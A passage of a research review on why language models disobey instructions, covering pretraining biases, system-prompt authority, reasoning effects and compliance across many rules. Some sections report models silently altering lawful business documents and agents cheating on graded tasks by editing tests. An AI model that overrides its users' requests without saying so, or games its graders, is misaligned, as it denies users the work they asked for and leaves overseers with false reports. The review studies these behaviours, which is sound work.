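| 1.5 billion, tuned | 25.4 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| 14 billion, base | 47.8 | 38.6 | 14.5 |
| 14 billion, tuned | 48.8 | 52.5 | 44.8 |

All three base models already did best with numbers, so instruction tuning did not create the preference. Tuning barely changed it in the two small models but removed most of it in the large one. Base models tend to keep writing after they have answered, which lowers their scores under strict scoring, but that would lower their scores with numbers too. Across the five pairs, with and without worked examples in the prompt, tuning raised average accuracy in nine of ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between labels in only five.

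This is fairly good evidence that the bias starts in pretraining, although it does not show which text is responsible. Alibaba does not publish the training text for Qwen's base models, and that text may include instructions with numbered options. Developers can evidently reduce the bias without building a larger model. Over three versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MMLU with Roman numerals rose from 8% to 25% and then 45%.

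### Instructions from operators and users

Ordinary web pages do not contain the special tokens that mark a system prompt. Any authority a model gives to the system role must therefore come from training on chat-formatted text, which developers mostly add after pretraining.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the system prompt's authority with simple conflicts. The system prompt might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. The researchers combined six kinds of conflict, including English against French and capitals against lowercase, with 100 writing tasks, and ran each conflict both ways, swapping which instruction was in the system prompt. When given only one constraint, the six models followed it between 75% and 91% of the time. When two constraints conflicted, average obedience to the system prompt ranged from 10% for a Qwen model with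 7 billion parameters to 46% for GPT-4o mini.

The models did much better when the prompt stated the ranking explicitly. Geng and colleagues labelled the instructions "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the models which to follow in a conflict. Obedience to the higher-ranked constraint rose from 14% to 80% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 20% to 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So these models could rank two instructions, but their training had not reliably taught them that the system role implies a ranking. The result also makes it less likely that Llama models resisted the scripted answers because Meta emphasizes obedience to system prompts, which was one of Camassa and Shiller's suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B seldom obeyed the system prompt in Geng and colleagues' tests, and the instruction in Camassa and Shiller's tests came from the user.

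To find out what the models preferred when nothing ranked the constraints, the researchers put both in the user's message and calculated

bias = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂)

where R₁ is the share of answers that satisfied only the first constraint and R₂ the share that satisfied only the second. A model with no preference scores 0, and one that always picks the same side scores 1 or −1. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, ten or more sentences to fewer than five, and leaving out certain words to including them. They differed on other points. Qwen strongly favoured answers under 50 words, for example, and Llama 3.1 8B favoured answers over 300.

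Geng and colleagues tentatively attribute the shared preferences to pretraining text or to the design of the networks, and the differences to each developer's choices. Pretraining text is a convincing explanation for the preference for lowercase, because almost any collection of text is mostly lowercase. It is less convincing for the number of sentences, because raters at several companies may all have preferred fuller answers. Qwen's results are also hard to reconcile with a simple preference about length from any stage of training. The model preferred at least ten sentences in one conflict and fewer than 50 words in another, and ten sentences rarely fit into 50 words.

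*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) also found that cues of authority, expertise and consensus, such as the phrase "CEO requires", influenced models more than the system and user roles did. This effect could plausibly come from pretraining, since people in books and on websites often defer to bosses and experts. But the models had all gone through post-training, which could have strengthened or produced the effect. A model might also reasonably take "CEO requires" as information about whose wishes count.

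A weakness of tests like these is that a system prompt differs from a user's message in more than its role. It also comes first and often reads like a policy. Laddha and colleagues separated the effects of these features in 14 open models with up to 122 billion parameters, using instructions about things like which tool to call or where to save a file. Position had a large effect. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. When the instructions were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time.

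The researchers then put an operator's policy, labeled as such, first in the conversation as either a system message or a user message, with identical wording. For OpenAI's gpt-oss models, they used the developer message, which plays a similar part to the system message. In tasks with tools and files, every model followed the policy less often, by 6 to 49 percentage points, when it came in the more privileged system or developer role. Since the words and their position were the same, the role itself must have made the policy weaker, and models learn about roles from chat-format training. These models had apparently learned to give more weight to the user, though training on ranked instructions is meant to do the opposite. OpenAI did train gpt-oss to rank its sources, and when those models took an action at all, they followed the operator's policy in most conflicts.

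*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found even larger differences between models. All eight instruction-tuned models in the study obeyed single rules about format, style and content at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt and the user disagreed, they obeyed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. Compared with putting both conflicting rules in one user message, putting one of them in the system prompt raised compliance with it by 45 percentage points for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and lowered it by 29 for Llama 3.1 8B. Given what Laddha and colleagues found about position, some of Llama's loss may come from splitting the rules across two messages rather than from the system role itself.

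Llama 3.1 8B had the ability to obey the system prompt. Balp-Straffon and colleagues raised its compliance on four of the conflicts from 13% to 53% by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal state as it generated text.

### Habits from example answers

People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning usually follow conventions, such as answering correctly, formatting advice neatly and adding comments to code. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) suspected that models learn these conventions so thoroughly that they follow them even when a user asks for something else. To test this, they wrote 1,012 items, half in English and half in Chinese, that go against eight such conventions. Other language models graded the answers, and 98% of their grades matched scores that human experts had checked.

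The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest English scores among 22 models.

| Type | Usual convention | Example of a test item | Scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | One of the options is right | A sum with four wrong options, which the model should point out | 6–66 |
| Intentional textual flaws | Text has no errors | Write three sentences with one, two and three typos | 14–88 |
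| Code without comments | Code has comments | Write a database command without comments | 62–86 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Advice comes in lists or paragraphs | Give ten tips without using either | 16–73 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | Answers are right | Answer ten easy questions but get only five right | 0–94 |
| Instructional induction | Familiar problems need the familiar method | Say how far two people ran on a 400-metre path, given their speeds | 38–71 |
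| Mid-turn instruction modification | Instructions stay the same | Ignore several withdrawn questions and answer the last | 40–85 |
| Counterfactual answering | Reference texts are true | Answer from a passage that says H.G. Wells wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles* | 46–85 |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, scoring 75.7% in English and 76.5% in Chinese. The researchers ran the test before the leading models of late 2026 existed.

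The models differed most when asked to give deliberately wrong answers. o3-mini scored 94% in English and DeepSeek V3.1 scored zero. When the researchers told ByteDance's own Doubao model to get only one of five easy questions right, it answered all five correctly. Claude 4 Opus scored 90% on this type but 30% on question correction. In one problem it calculated that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, noted that this was not among the options, and chose 45 grams. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B showed roughly the reverse pattern, scoring 33% on deliberate errors and 66% on question correction. A general tendency to follow training conventions would not produce such different results.

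Scores also differed by language. When asked for deliberate errors, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 58% in English and 95% in Chinese, although the items were translations of each other. If the model had simply learned to always give correct answers, it should have failed about equally in both languages. Its training may have covered unusual requests better in Chinese.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to supervised fine-tuning, but their experiments cannot show this because they tested no base models and did not vary the example answers the models learned from. They cite the poor results of Qwen's "Instruct" models as evidence. However, the "Thinking" versions that did better had also gone through post-training, so the comparison does not show that post-training caused the failures.

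Many of the conventions are also common in ordinary text. Exam questions on the web nearly always have a right answer, published code often has comments, and a model can learn who wrote a famous novel from pretraining alone. A model's failure to misspell words or leave out lists when asked probably comes from post-training, since the web is full of spelling mistakes and most prose has no bullet points. Post-training may also have made models better at leaving out code comments. Even the weakest model did so 62% of the time, perhaps because programmers often ask for this and the example answers include it.

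Some of the failures have little to do with conventions. Claude 4 Opus was asked to put three typos in a sentence but put in four ("colur", "chosn", "naturaly" and "safty"). It misspelled words as instructed but got the number wrong. The questions with no right option contain no unusual instruction, so a model that picks the nearest option may be following the user's apparent intent.

The benchmark is more useful as a test of whether models can follow unfamiliar instructions, which is how Zhang and colleagues mainly present it. Qwen3-235B-Instruct ranked fifth of 15 models on the original IFEval and last on this test. This fits Pyatkin and colleagues' finding that models had learned IFEval's types of constraint too specifically. Most models also seem able to give correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the best of 32 attempts, four of the five models they tried scored about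 90% or more. Developers could therefore probably make such answers more common by rewarding them.

### Silent changes to business documents

In the tests so far, a model that broke a rule usually produced something more conventional than the user had asked for. A model can also change a request because it has learned to use its own judgement. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear and lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that two companies had already negotiated, writing a staff policy or updating internal software. A model could suggest changes if it kept them separate from the draft. The paper counted a response as a silent override if the model weakened or altered the instructions without saying so.

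Claude Opus 5.5 did this for 42.8% of the prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 for 29.7%. The other 13 models had a combined rate of 5.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon had the highest rate among them, at 13.8%. These figures count incomplete tests as having no override. Without those tests, the rate was 46.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35.8% for Claude Fable 5.2.

AlShikh co-founded Writer, a company that sells its own AI models to businesses, so an independent replication would be valuable. Deciding whether a contract clause weakens an instruction also takes more judgement than counting words, and a stricter or more lenient grader could get quite different rates. The difference between the Claude models and the rest is large enough that it would probably remain if the standard changed moderately.

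Text statistics could explain part of this. Most contracts and staff policies contain cautious standard wording, so a model might replace an unusual term with a common one, much as GPT-4 turned "otters" into "others". The 13 models other than the two Claude models seem to show something like this in legal work, where they overrode 19.9% of instructions. On McCoy and colleagues' account, stronger models should be less prone to this error, but the two Claude models, which are among the strongest available, overrode instructions in 70.8% of legal prompts.

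Anthropic's later training is therefore a more likely cause of the difference. The company trains Claude to weigh a user's instructions against possible harm to other people. The Claude models' highest rates were in law, personnel, healthcare and finance, where the wording of a document can hurt someone who did not help write it. This is an inference from the pattern of results. Comparing the finished models with earlier versions from the same training would test it directly.

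AlShikh also questioned Claude about 65 of the overrides over four turns. In 75.4% of these cases, the model said it had substituted its own judgement for the user's. In another 20.0%, it avoided the question, denied the change or kept its caveats. The admissions are weak evidence of what caused the changes, because a confession naturally follows four rounds of criticism, whatever happened earlier. Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology is not evidence of anything. Even without such pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong account of how it added 36 and 59.

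Breunig, writing about programmers who accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their work, suggests that proactive behaviour can look like sabotage. A model that has learned to anticipate what users need will sometimes make changes they did not want. On this reading, the overrides are a side effect of training for helpfulness and need not involve any judgement about harm. But excessive helpfulness should add unwanted material to all sorts of documents, while concern about harm should mainly weaken terms that could hurt someone. The overrides are concentrated in law and personnel, which fits concern about harm better.

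A company can also limit a model deliberately. Breunig quotes Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which said that certain safeguards concerning AI development "will not be visible to the user". These safeguards could alter the prompt or the model's internal state. Anthropic dropped the plan after researchers criticized it. Hidden safeguards like these would not explain altered payment terms, but they may cause other failures that come from neither text nor training.

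Models can also disagree with an instruction openly, which gives the user a chance to respond. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested six models on 100 items that told them to suppress their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 complied while openly objecting 17 times and refused 8 times. GPT-5 objected 5 times and refused 16 times, and the other four models refused once in total. In the study by Xu and Wu, Claude Code mostly followed the outdated instruction files but reported the conflict. So even one developer's models do not respond consistently to doubtful instructions.

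### Cheating on graded tasks

Rewards can teach a model to break rules if the grader does not notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves a difficult programming task honestly in 2% of its attempts and cheats in 1%, for example by editing the test that checks its program. If the grader accepts both, a third of the rewarded attempts are cheats, and training makes cheating more likely along with honest solutions. Cheating may spread faster if the same cheat works on many tasks while each honest solution works on only one.

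Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, described this concern at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, according to Forbes Australia. He said that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Yoon and colleagues' model that answered only "config" is a small example of this. Because they tested it before and after reward training, their result is stronger evidence about the cause than any test of finished models.

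In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

Google made both the model that cheated in 8.0% of runs and the one that cheated in 62.8%. Pretraining text is unlikely to explain such a large difference between two models from the same company. The newer model's rate could be lower because of better graders, penalties for cheating, or greater ability, since a more capable model can solve more tasks without cheating. The figures don't show which of these lowered the rate.

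Claude Fable 5.2 rarely cheated in one test but silently changed almost 30% of AlShikh's business requests in another. The tests measure very different behaviour, so a low score on one is little reason to expect a low score on the other. In October 2026, OpenAI also described cases in which its own agents had misbehaved, and it could not satisfactorily explain some of them.

### Comparing versions of the same model

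The clearest way to find the source of a failure is to give the same test to a base model and to the versions that developers save after each later stage. One difficulty is that a base model may not answer the question at all, so counting its failures would exaggerate how much disobedience comes from text. Researchers can avoid this by supplying both answers and measuring which one the model finds more probable:

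preference for obeying = ln P(obedient answer | prompt) − ln P(habitual answer | prompt)

Suppose this is −2 for the base model, +1 after supervised fine-tuning and −1 after reinforcement learning. In that case, the habit came from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning overcame it and reinforcement learning brought it back. Testing just the finished model would show only the −1. The two answers should be about equally long, since longer texts have lower probabilities.

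Existing comparisons each cover part of this sequence. Lim and Lim tested base and tuned models but nothing in between, so they cannot separate the effects of training on example answers from those of training on preferences or rewards. Camassa and Shiller compared three stages of OLMo's post-training and found that preference tuning brought the improvement, but they left out the base model. Pandere and colleagues compared base and tuned models, but on false statements instead of instructions.

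A failure that remains after the last stage of training may come from the first. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, showed this for reasoning problems by changing the pretraining text and keeping the reward training the same. They first looked for phrases typical of failed attempts after reward training. When a small OLMo 2 model worked on school mathematics problems, attempts containing phrases such as "Let's recheck" succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the others. The phrase appeared many times in the model's training text, but the model had not learned what to do after writing it.

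The researchers then collected 35 million tokens of training text containing these phrases, trained the base model on it and repeated the same reward training. For comparison, they did the same with an equal amount of text selected using neutral phrases such as "step 1". The targeted text gave better results in 10 of 11 settings. The gains were small, at 2.0 percentage points on the school mathematics problems, and scores varied by about one point between repeated runs. But because the reward training was identical, the improvement must have come from the added text.

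The same design would work for instructions. Researchers could add text with Roman-numeral answer options to a base model's training, apply the same instruction tuning as before, and see whether the preference for numbers shrinks. Outsiders could run this experiment on Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute has published the model's data and intermediate versions. Only the companies that trained Claude, GPT and Gemini have the earlier versions of those models.

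## Whether reasoning before answering makes models obey more reliably

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, either because a user asks them to or because their developers trained them to. This reasoning helps models follow some rules but makes others harder to follow. GPT-5.2, for example, resisted scripted answers far better with its reasoning on. Models are especially bad at following rules about the reasoning itself.

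### How written steps make the right answer more probable

Suppose a model has to decode "FDW", which someone wrote in a cipher with a shift of 3. Without steps, the next token must already be the answer or the start of it, so the model has to undo the shift in a single pass through its layers. With steps, it can first write that F becomes C, then that D becomes A, then that W becomes T. Each of these is a small prediction, and once C, A and T are in the input, "CAT" is by far the most likely continuation. In terms of probabilities,

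P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(steps | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, steps)

where the sum runs over every sequence of steps the model might write. Steps help when the model is likely to write ones that make the right answer probable. If it gets each letter right 95% of the time and copies the result correctly 99% of the time, it decodes a three-letter word with a probability of 0.95³ × 0.99, or about 85%. For a seven-letter word, this falls to 69%.

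In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) gave GPT-4 seven-letter words to decode from a shift cipher. When it answered without writing out steps, it got none right for most shift sizes. When it worked letter by letter, it averaged 32%, which corresponds to about 85% accuracy per letter if the errors are independent. It was nearly perfect at an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

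GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew, as we would expect if each extra place is another chance for an error. It rose again for shifts above 20, apparently because GPT-4 could also count the other way (undoing a shift of 25 takes only one step forward). Accuracy also spiked at 13, the most common shift on the web, and it ranged from 26% for the least probable answers, strings like "xcbrouw", to 70% for the most probable, words like "mariner". Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was reasoning, but noisily, and that memory and probability also affected the result.

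Writing out reasoning steps before answering could help a model follow an instruction. If a model writes that the user wants exactly three bullet points and then plans three, the rule is restated close to the answer and the plan already satisfies it. The model can also check a draft against the rule. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21% to 55% of responses from reasoning models, compared with 3% to 15% for similar models not trained to reason. On two text benchmarks, planning was about equally common in both groups. Training to reason may therefore add more checking than planning, although these benchmarks did not test whether models follow instructions.

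Reasoning before answering could also make models obey less reliably. Long reasoning puts more text between the instruction and the answer. And if developers reward only correct final answers, training reinforces whatever steps lead to them, including steps that leave out a rule about format.

### Probability effects in o1 and later models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests from *Embers of Autoregression* on o1. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words only 3% of the time, but o1 did so 99.9% of the time, almost the same as its 100% for first letters. On the original tests, the effect of a task's rarity had nearly disappeared for o1.

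o1's advantage on common versions of a task over rare ones reappeared when the tasks were harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. When the hidden message was improbable, it decoded ciphers with a shift of 13 better than those with a shift of 12. The probability of the answer also still mattered. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, and it wrote more tokens when the answer was improbable.

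McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability may affect both how a model writes its reasoning steps and how it chooses between possible lines of reasoning. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, saw behaviour that fits the second idea. When QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, had to decode nonsense words, it kept questioning its answers because they were not English, and it ran out of tokens without settling on one. Checking whether an answer looks normal does not help a model follow a rule that requires unusual text.

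DeepSeek-R1's output showed similar doubts, but it got its one decoding question right. It then had to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3, which gives "udnler coptzh". It could work out the letters correctly, but its final answer was wrong in all five attempts. Four answers swapped two neighbouring letters, and two of those swaps produced the common pair "th", as the probability view would predict. However, five attempts at one question are too few to establish a pattern.

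More recent evidence is limited. *SyntaxBench* (October 2026) tested newer models on tasks that involve single letters. Reasoning made essentially no difference to Gemma 4 31B on tasks it already did almost perfectly, and it made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognizing palindromes. This suggests that reasoning steps add little once a model can apply a rule directly. But the comparison did not vary the probability of the answer, so we can't tell whether the effect seen in o1 is weaker in newer models.

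### Unusual requests with and without reasoning

The best evidence that reasoning helps models follow instructions comes from *Inverse IFEval*, the test of requests that go against training conventions. The table compares versions of two Qwen3 models with and without reasoning on the English items.

| Type of request | 235B without (%) | 235B with (%) | 30B without (%) | 30B with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
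| Question correction | 35 | 6 | 27 | 11 |
| Intentional textual flaws | 36 | 57 | 14 | 47 |
| Code without comments | 85 | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 22 | 58 | 16 | 31 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 22 | 58 | 14 | 57 |
| Instructional induction | 47 | 40 | 38 | 48 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | 59 | 65 | 40 | 60 |
| Counterfactual answering | 52 | 69 | 46 | 72 |
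| Overall | 40 | 54 | 30 | 49 |

Reasoning first produces some of its largest gains on requests for wrong answers and typos. This makes sense, because a model that must get exactly five of ten questions right can decide in advance which five to miss. The large loss is on questions where none of the options is correct. This may be because developers train reasoning models on problems that have a right answer, so the models learn to pick an answer even when they should object.

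Qwen's reasoning and non-reasoning versions went through different post-training, so the table can't separate the effect of reasoning before answering from the effect of that training.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, avoided this problem by turning reasoning on and off in the same models. On IFEval, five Qwen3 models followed all the rules in a prompt 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points less often with reasoning on, while four Hunyuan models from Tencent did equally well or up to 3.3 points better. These differences are small partly because gains on some prompts offset losses on others. Qwen3-14B, for example, passed 4.8% of all prompts only with reasoning on and 5.4% only with it off.

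Senthil Kumar grouped IFEval's 25 types of rule by how reasoning affected compliance in the Qwen models. Reasoning raised compliance by 5.3 points on rules that require counting or coordinating parts of the whole answer, and lowered it by 8.5 points on rules about exact form, which a single stray comma can break. Some difference between the groups was inevitable in the Qwen models, because their results defined the groups, so the pattern had to be tested on other models. In all four Hunyuan models, reasoning raised compliance by 11 to 20 points on the first group and lowered it by 5 to 10 points on the second.

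Much of the loss on exact form seems to come from longer answers, which give a model more chances to make a mistake. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss was only about 2 points.

Models also sometimes broke rules they had written about in their reasoning. Another model scored how relevant the reasoning was to each rule. For rules that needed counting or coordination, this score was almost unrelated to whether the final answer complied (a correlation of about 0.02). The most relevant passage usually came in the first third of the reasoning. A model may consider a rule early, solve the rest of the task, and then fail to apply it.

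### Rules that get lost during long reasoning

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 420 maths questions combined with one, two or three checkable rules, such as using no commas or ending with a set phrase. The best model, Qwen3-14B, followed all the rules in only 50.7% of its answers. This is a poor result, but it does not show that reasoning was the cause.

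Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on worked solutions, then rewarded it for correct answers. Its average maths score rose from 13.6% to 32.8%, but the share of answers that followed every rule fell from 16.0% (67 answers) to 7.6% (32 answers). The same training also lowered compliance in three other models, but only by five to nine answers each, which could easily be chance.

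Fu and colleagues then tested whether distance from the instruction matters. Each time a small DeepSeek model was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The more often they did this, the fewer rules it followed. They also repeated the rules at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. This raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Since the repetition added no new information, the improvement in compliance is hard to explain unless the rules had partly lost their influence on the model during its reasoning.

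Asking a model to reason can also reduce compliance on tasks that involve no maths. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to think step by step before answering IFEval's prompts. Compliance fell in 13 of 14 models, and Llama 3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%.

To find out why, the researchers measured the models' attention to the words of the rule at each position in the answer, averaging the attention weights across heads and layers. These weights were usually lower after reasoning. Some of that drop is automatic, because reasoning adds many tokens that take up some of the attention. Stronger evidence comes from a small Qwen model, where attention fell further when reasoning led the model to break a rule than when reasoning helped. But this is still a correlation, and a similar clue proved misleading in Rana's study of forbidden words.

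Li and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the length of the reasoning and compliance, while Fu and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with lower compliance. Part of the disagreement may come from Fu and colleagues' use of maths problems, since harder problems take longer to solve and models follow fewer rules on them anyway. That would not explain why compliance also fell when Fu and colleagues forced a model to keep reasoning, but they tried this on only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

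Li and colleagues also read the individual answers. Reasoning often helped with formats such as valid JSON, a standard way of structuring data, and with unusual requests such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model added an explanation or translation that the rule did not allow. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to repeat the user's request before suggesting a name for a fashion company, and it did so only with reasoning. But its reasoning doesn't mention repeating the request, and the model chose the name "Cipher" there before proposing "Thread" in its answer, so it is hard to see how the written steps could have caused the improvement.

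The harm was much smaller in models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without its reasoning mode and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. Turning on a built-in reasoning mode should therefore do much less harm than adding "think step by step" to an ordinary model's prompt.

Some models followed more rules when they checked a finished draft than when they only reasoned first. Qwen2.5-7B followed 63.6% of the rules when it answered directly, 57.7% when it reasoned first, and 74.3% when it then reviewed and could revise its answer. The smallest Llama model got worse at each stage, falling from 49.0% to 40.7% and then 34.9%, presumably because it could not spot its own mistakes well enough.

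### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users sometimes tell a model how to reason, for example in their own language so that they can read the steps. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, tested six open reasoning models with 300 such instructions. The models followed them 15.6% of the time in the reasoning they wrote before answering. When the researchers moved the reasoning into the visible answer and applied the same rules there, compliance was 57.3%. Both figures measure written reasoning, so the difference depends on where the model writes it.

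In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to reason in fewer than five words, but it began with 12 words noting that the user wanted this. A model can use its reasoning to plan an answer that follows a rule, but it has no earlier step in which to plan the reasoning. Restating the rule might help with the answer, but it can be enough to break a rule about the reasoning.

Compliance also varied widely with the type of rule. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, so models can control some features of their reasoning, but none of the six models ever reasoned in JSON or entirely in capitals. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that the learned openings of models' reasoning often outweigh instructions about how to reason, although the newer GLM-5.2 complied about half the time.

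In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) told models which kind of logic to use. Deduction applies a general rule to a case, induction infers a rule from cases, and abduction looks for the best explanation. Each question suited one kind, but the researchers asked models to use each of the three in turn, so two-thirds of the instructions were unsuitable. Models obeyed about 28% of these unsuitable instructions (18.6% of all responses), and in 43.5% of all responses they used the suitable kind instead. Turning on Qwen's reasoning mode made it choose the suitable kind more often and obey less.

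This disobedience is often helpful. On a set of logic puzzles, answers that used suitable reasoning were 20 to 40 points more accurate than answers that followed an unsuitable instruction. Some instructions also misdescribed the task. The deduction instruction told the model that it had a general rule to apply, but a question that asks for the next number in a sequence doesn't provide one.

The models sometimes only appeared to comply. When asked to use abduction to judge whether Missoula is in Montana, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that it was looking for the "most probable and simplest hypothesis", but then took the answer directly from a statement in the prompt, which is deduction.

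Models also often fail to stop reasoning. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash still included visible reasoning in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions with its reasoning mode off. Turning off the mode is not an instruction to give just the answer, so this result alone doesn't show disobedience. But when the researchers strictly told five models to give just the answer to such questions, the models complied only about 40% of the time. Their accuracy was also about 15 points lower under that instruction than with the mode simply turned off.

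A model with reasoning turned off may still write the same reasoning steps in its answer, so comparing models with reasoning on and off could understate how much the steps help or hurt. The problem is probably smaller for multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, where Lei and colleagues found less visible reasoning.

### What the instruction governs and what training rewarded

Differences in what the instructions govern explain much of the conflict between these results. When an instruction changes what the right answer is, such as a request for five wrong answers out of ten, reasoning steps help the model work out what to write. When it sets the exact form of the text, there is less to work out, and a longer answer creates more opportunities to break the rule. When it governs the reasoning itself, the model has to comply from the first word, with no earlier steps to help it.

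Rewards for correct final answers probably explain much of the rest. A rule that makes correct answers less likely, such as one that requires unsuitable logic or skipped steps, conflicts with those rewards. A rule about commas has little effect on whether the answer is correct, so the training does little to reinforce following it. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the models they tested ignored instructions about reasoning because developers gave little attention to the reasoning text during training.

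If that is right, training on such instructions should improve compliance, and it did. Kwon and colleagues rewrote reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B so that it followed the rules, then trained the model on 238 of the resulting examples. Its compliance rose from 11% to 27%, but its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. With more examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. They attribute the lost accuracy to overfitting, since the training questions were quite different from the test questions. A broader set of training questions might avoid some of the loss, but they did not try one.

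## How reliable compliance is across many rules and repeated attempts

Suppose a company gives a model 80 rules for answering customers' emails, and the model keeps each rule 99% of the time. If it breaks each rule independently of the others, the chance that an email keeps all 80 is

P(all kept) = 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45

so more than half of the emails break at least one rule. If the model keeps each rule 95% of the time, fewer than 2% of the emails are free of violations. For 99% of emails to keep all 80 rules, the model would have to keep each rule about 99.987% of the time, which means breaking it once in roughly 8,000 emails.

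The same calculation applies to a single rule over many attempts. A model that keeps a rule 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 conversations without breaking it.

### When failures are not independent

If a model follows each of 80 rules in 99% of the emails it writes, an email breaks 0.8 rules on average. The share of emails that break no rules can range from 20%, if no email breaks more than one, to 99%, if the same 1% of emails break all 80.

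Violations usually cluster to some extent, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose the model keeps each rule 96% of the time on the hardest fifth of the emails and 99.75% of the time on the rest. The average is still 99%, but

P(all kept) = 0.2 × 0.96⁸⁰ + 0.8 × 0.9975⁸⁰ ≈ 0.66

Clustering has raised the share of emails with no violations from 45% to 66%. It has also left a group of hard emails, only 4% of which have no violations.

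Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested how well multiplying a model's compliance rates for individual rules predicts how often it follows all of them. They gave models 216 writing tasks with one to ten compatible rules and checked every rule with a program. Using the rates at which each model kept each rule on its own, the predictions for ten rules were off by an average of 34 percentage points across six models. The error fell to 2 points when they used the rates at which the model kept each rule with the other nine present.

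Treating failures as independent was therefore accurate enough, but only when each rule's failure rate was measured with all the rules in place. Models followed each rule less often when they were given others too. In a coding test with six style rules, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed a line-length limit 99% of the time when it was the only rule, but 20% of the time alongside the other five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. Another rule required an MIT software licence notice, and the models may have broken the limit by writing the notice's long sentences on single lines.

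In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025), Llama 3.3 70B followed 88% of the rules when there were two and 66% when there were ten. The researchers think part of the decline comes from "soft conflicts", which are pairs of rules that are hard but not impossible to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words and never repeating a word. To measure conflict, they gave the model each pair of rules separately and scored how often it broke at least one. The average score rose from 0.24 for sets of two rules to 2.03 for sets of ten.

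The score rises because it adds up pairs, and each rule in a set of ten has nine partners instead of one. Per partner, the score is 0.24 for two rules and 0.23 for ten, so the rise is not evidence of more conflict. A model that keeps each rule 88% of the time would break at least one of two rules in 23% of its responses even if the rules were unrelated, so the score mostly measures how hard the individual rules are.

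### Tests with up to 500 rules

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes IFScale, a 2025 test in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words, with each word counting as one rule. With 500 words, even the best model included only 68%. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed nearly every rule up to a certain number and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily. When there were many rules, most errors were missing words. At 150 to 200 rules, models broke the later ones on the list noticeably more often than the earlier ones.

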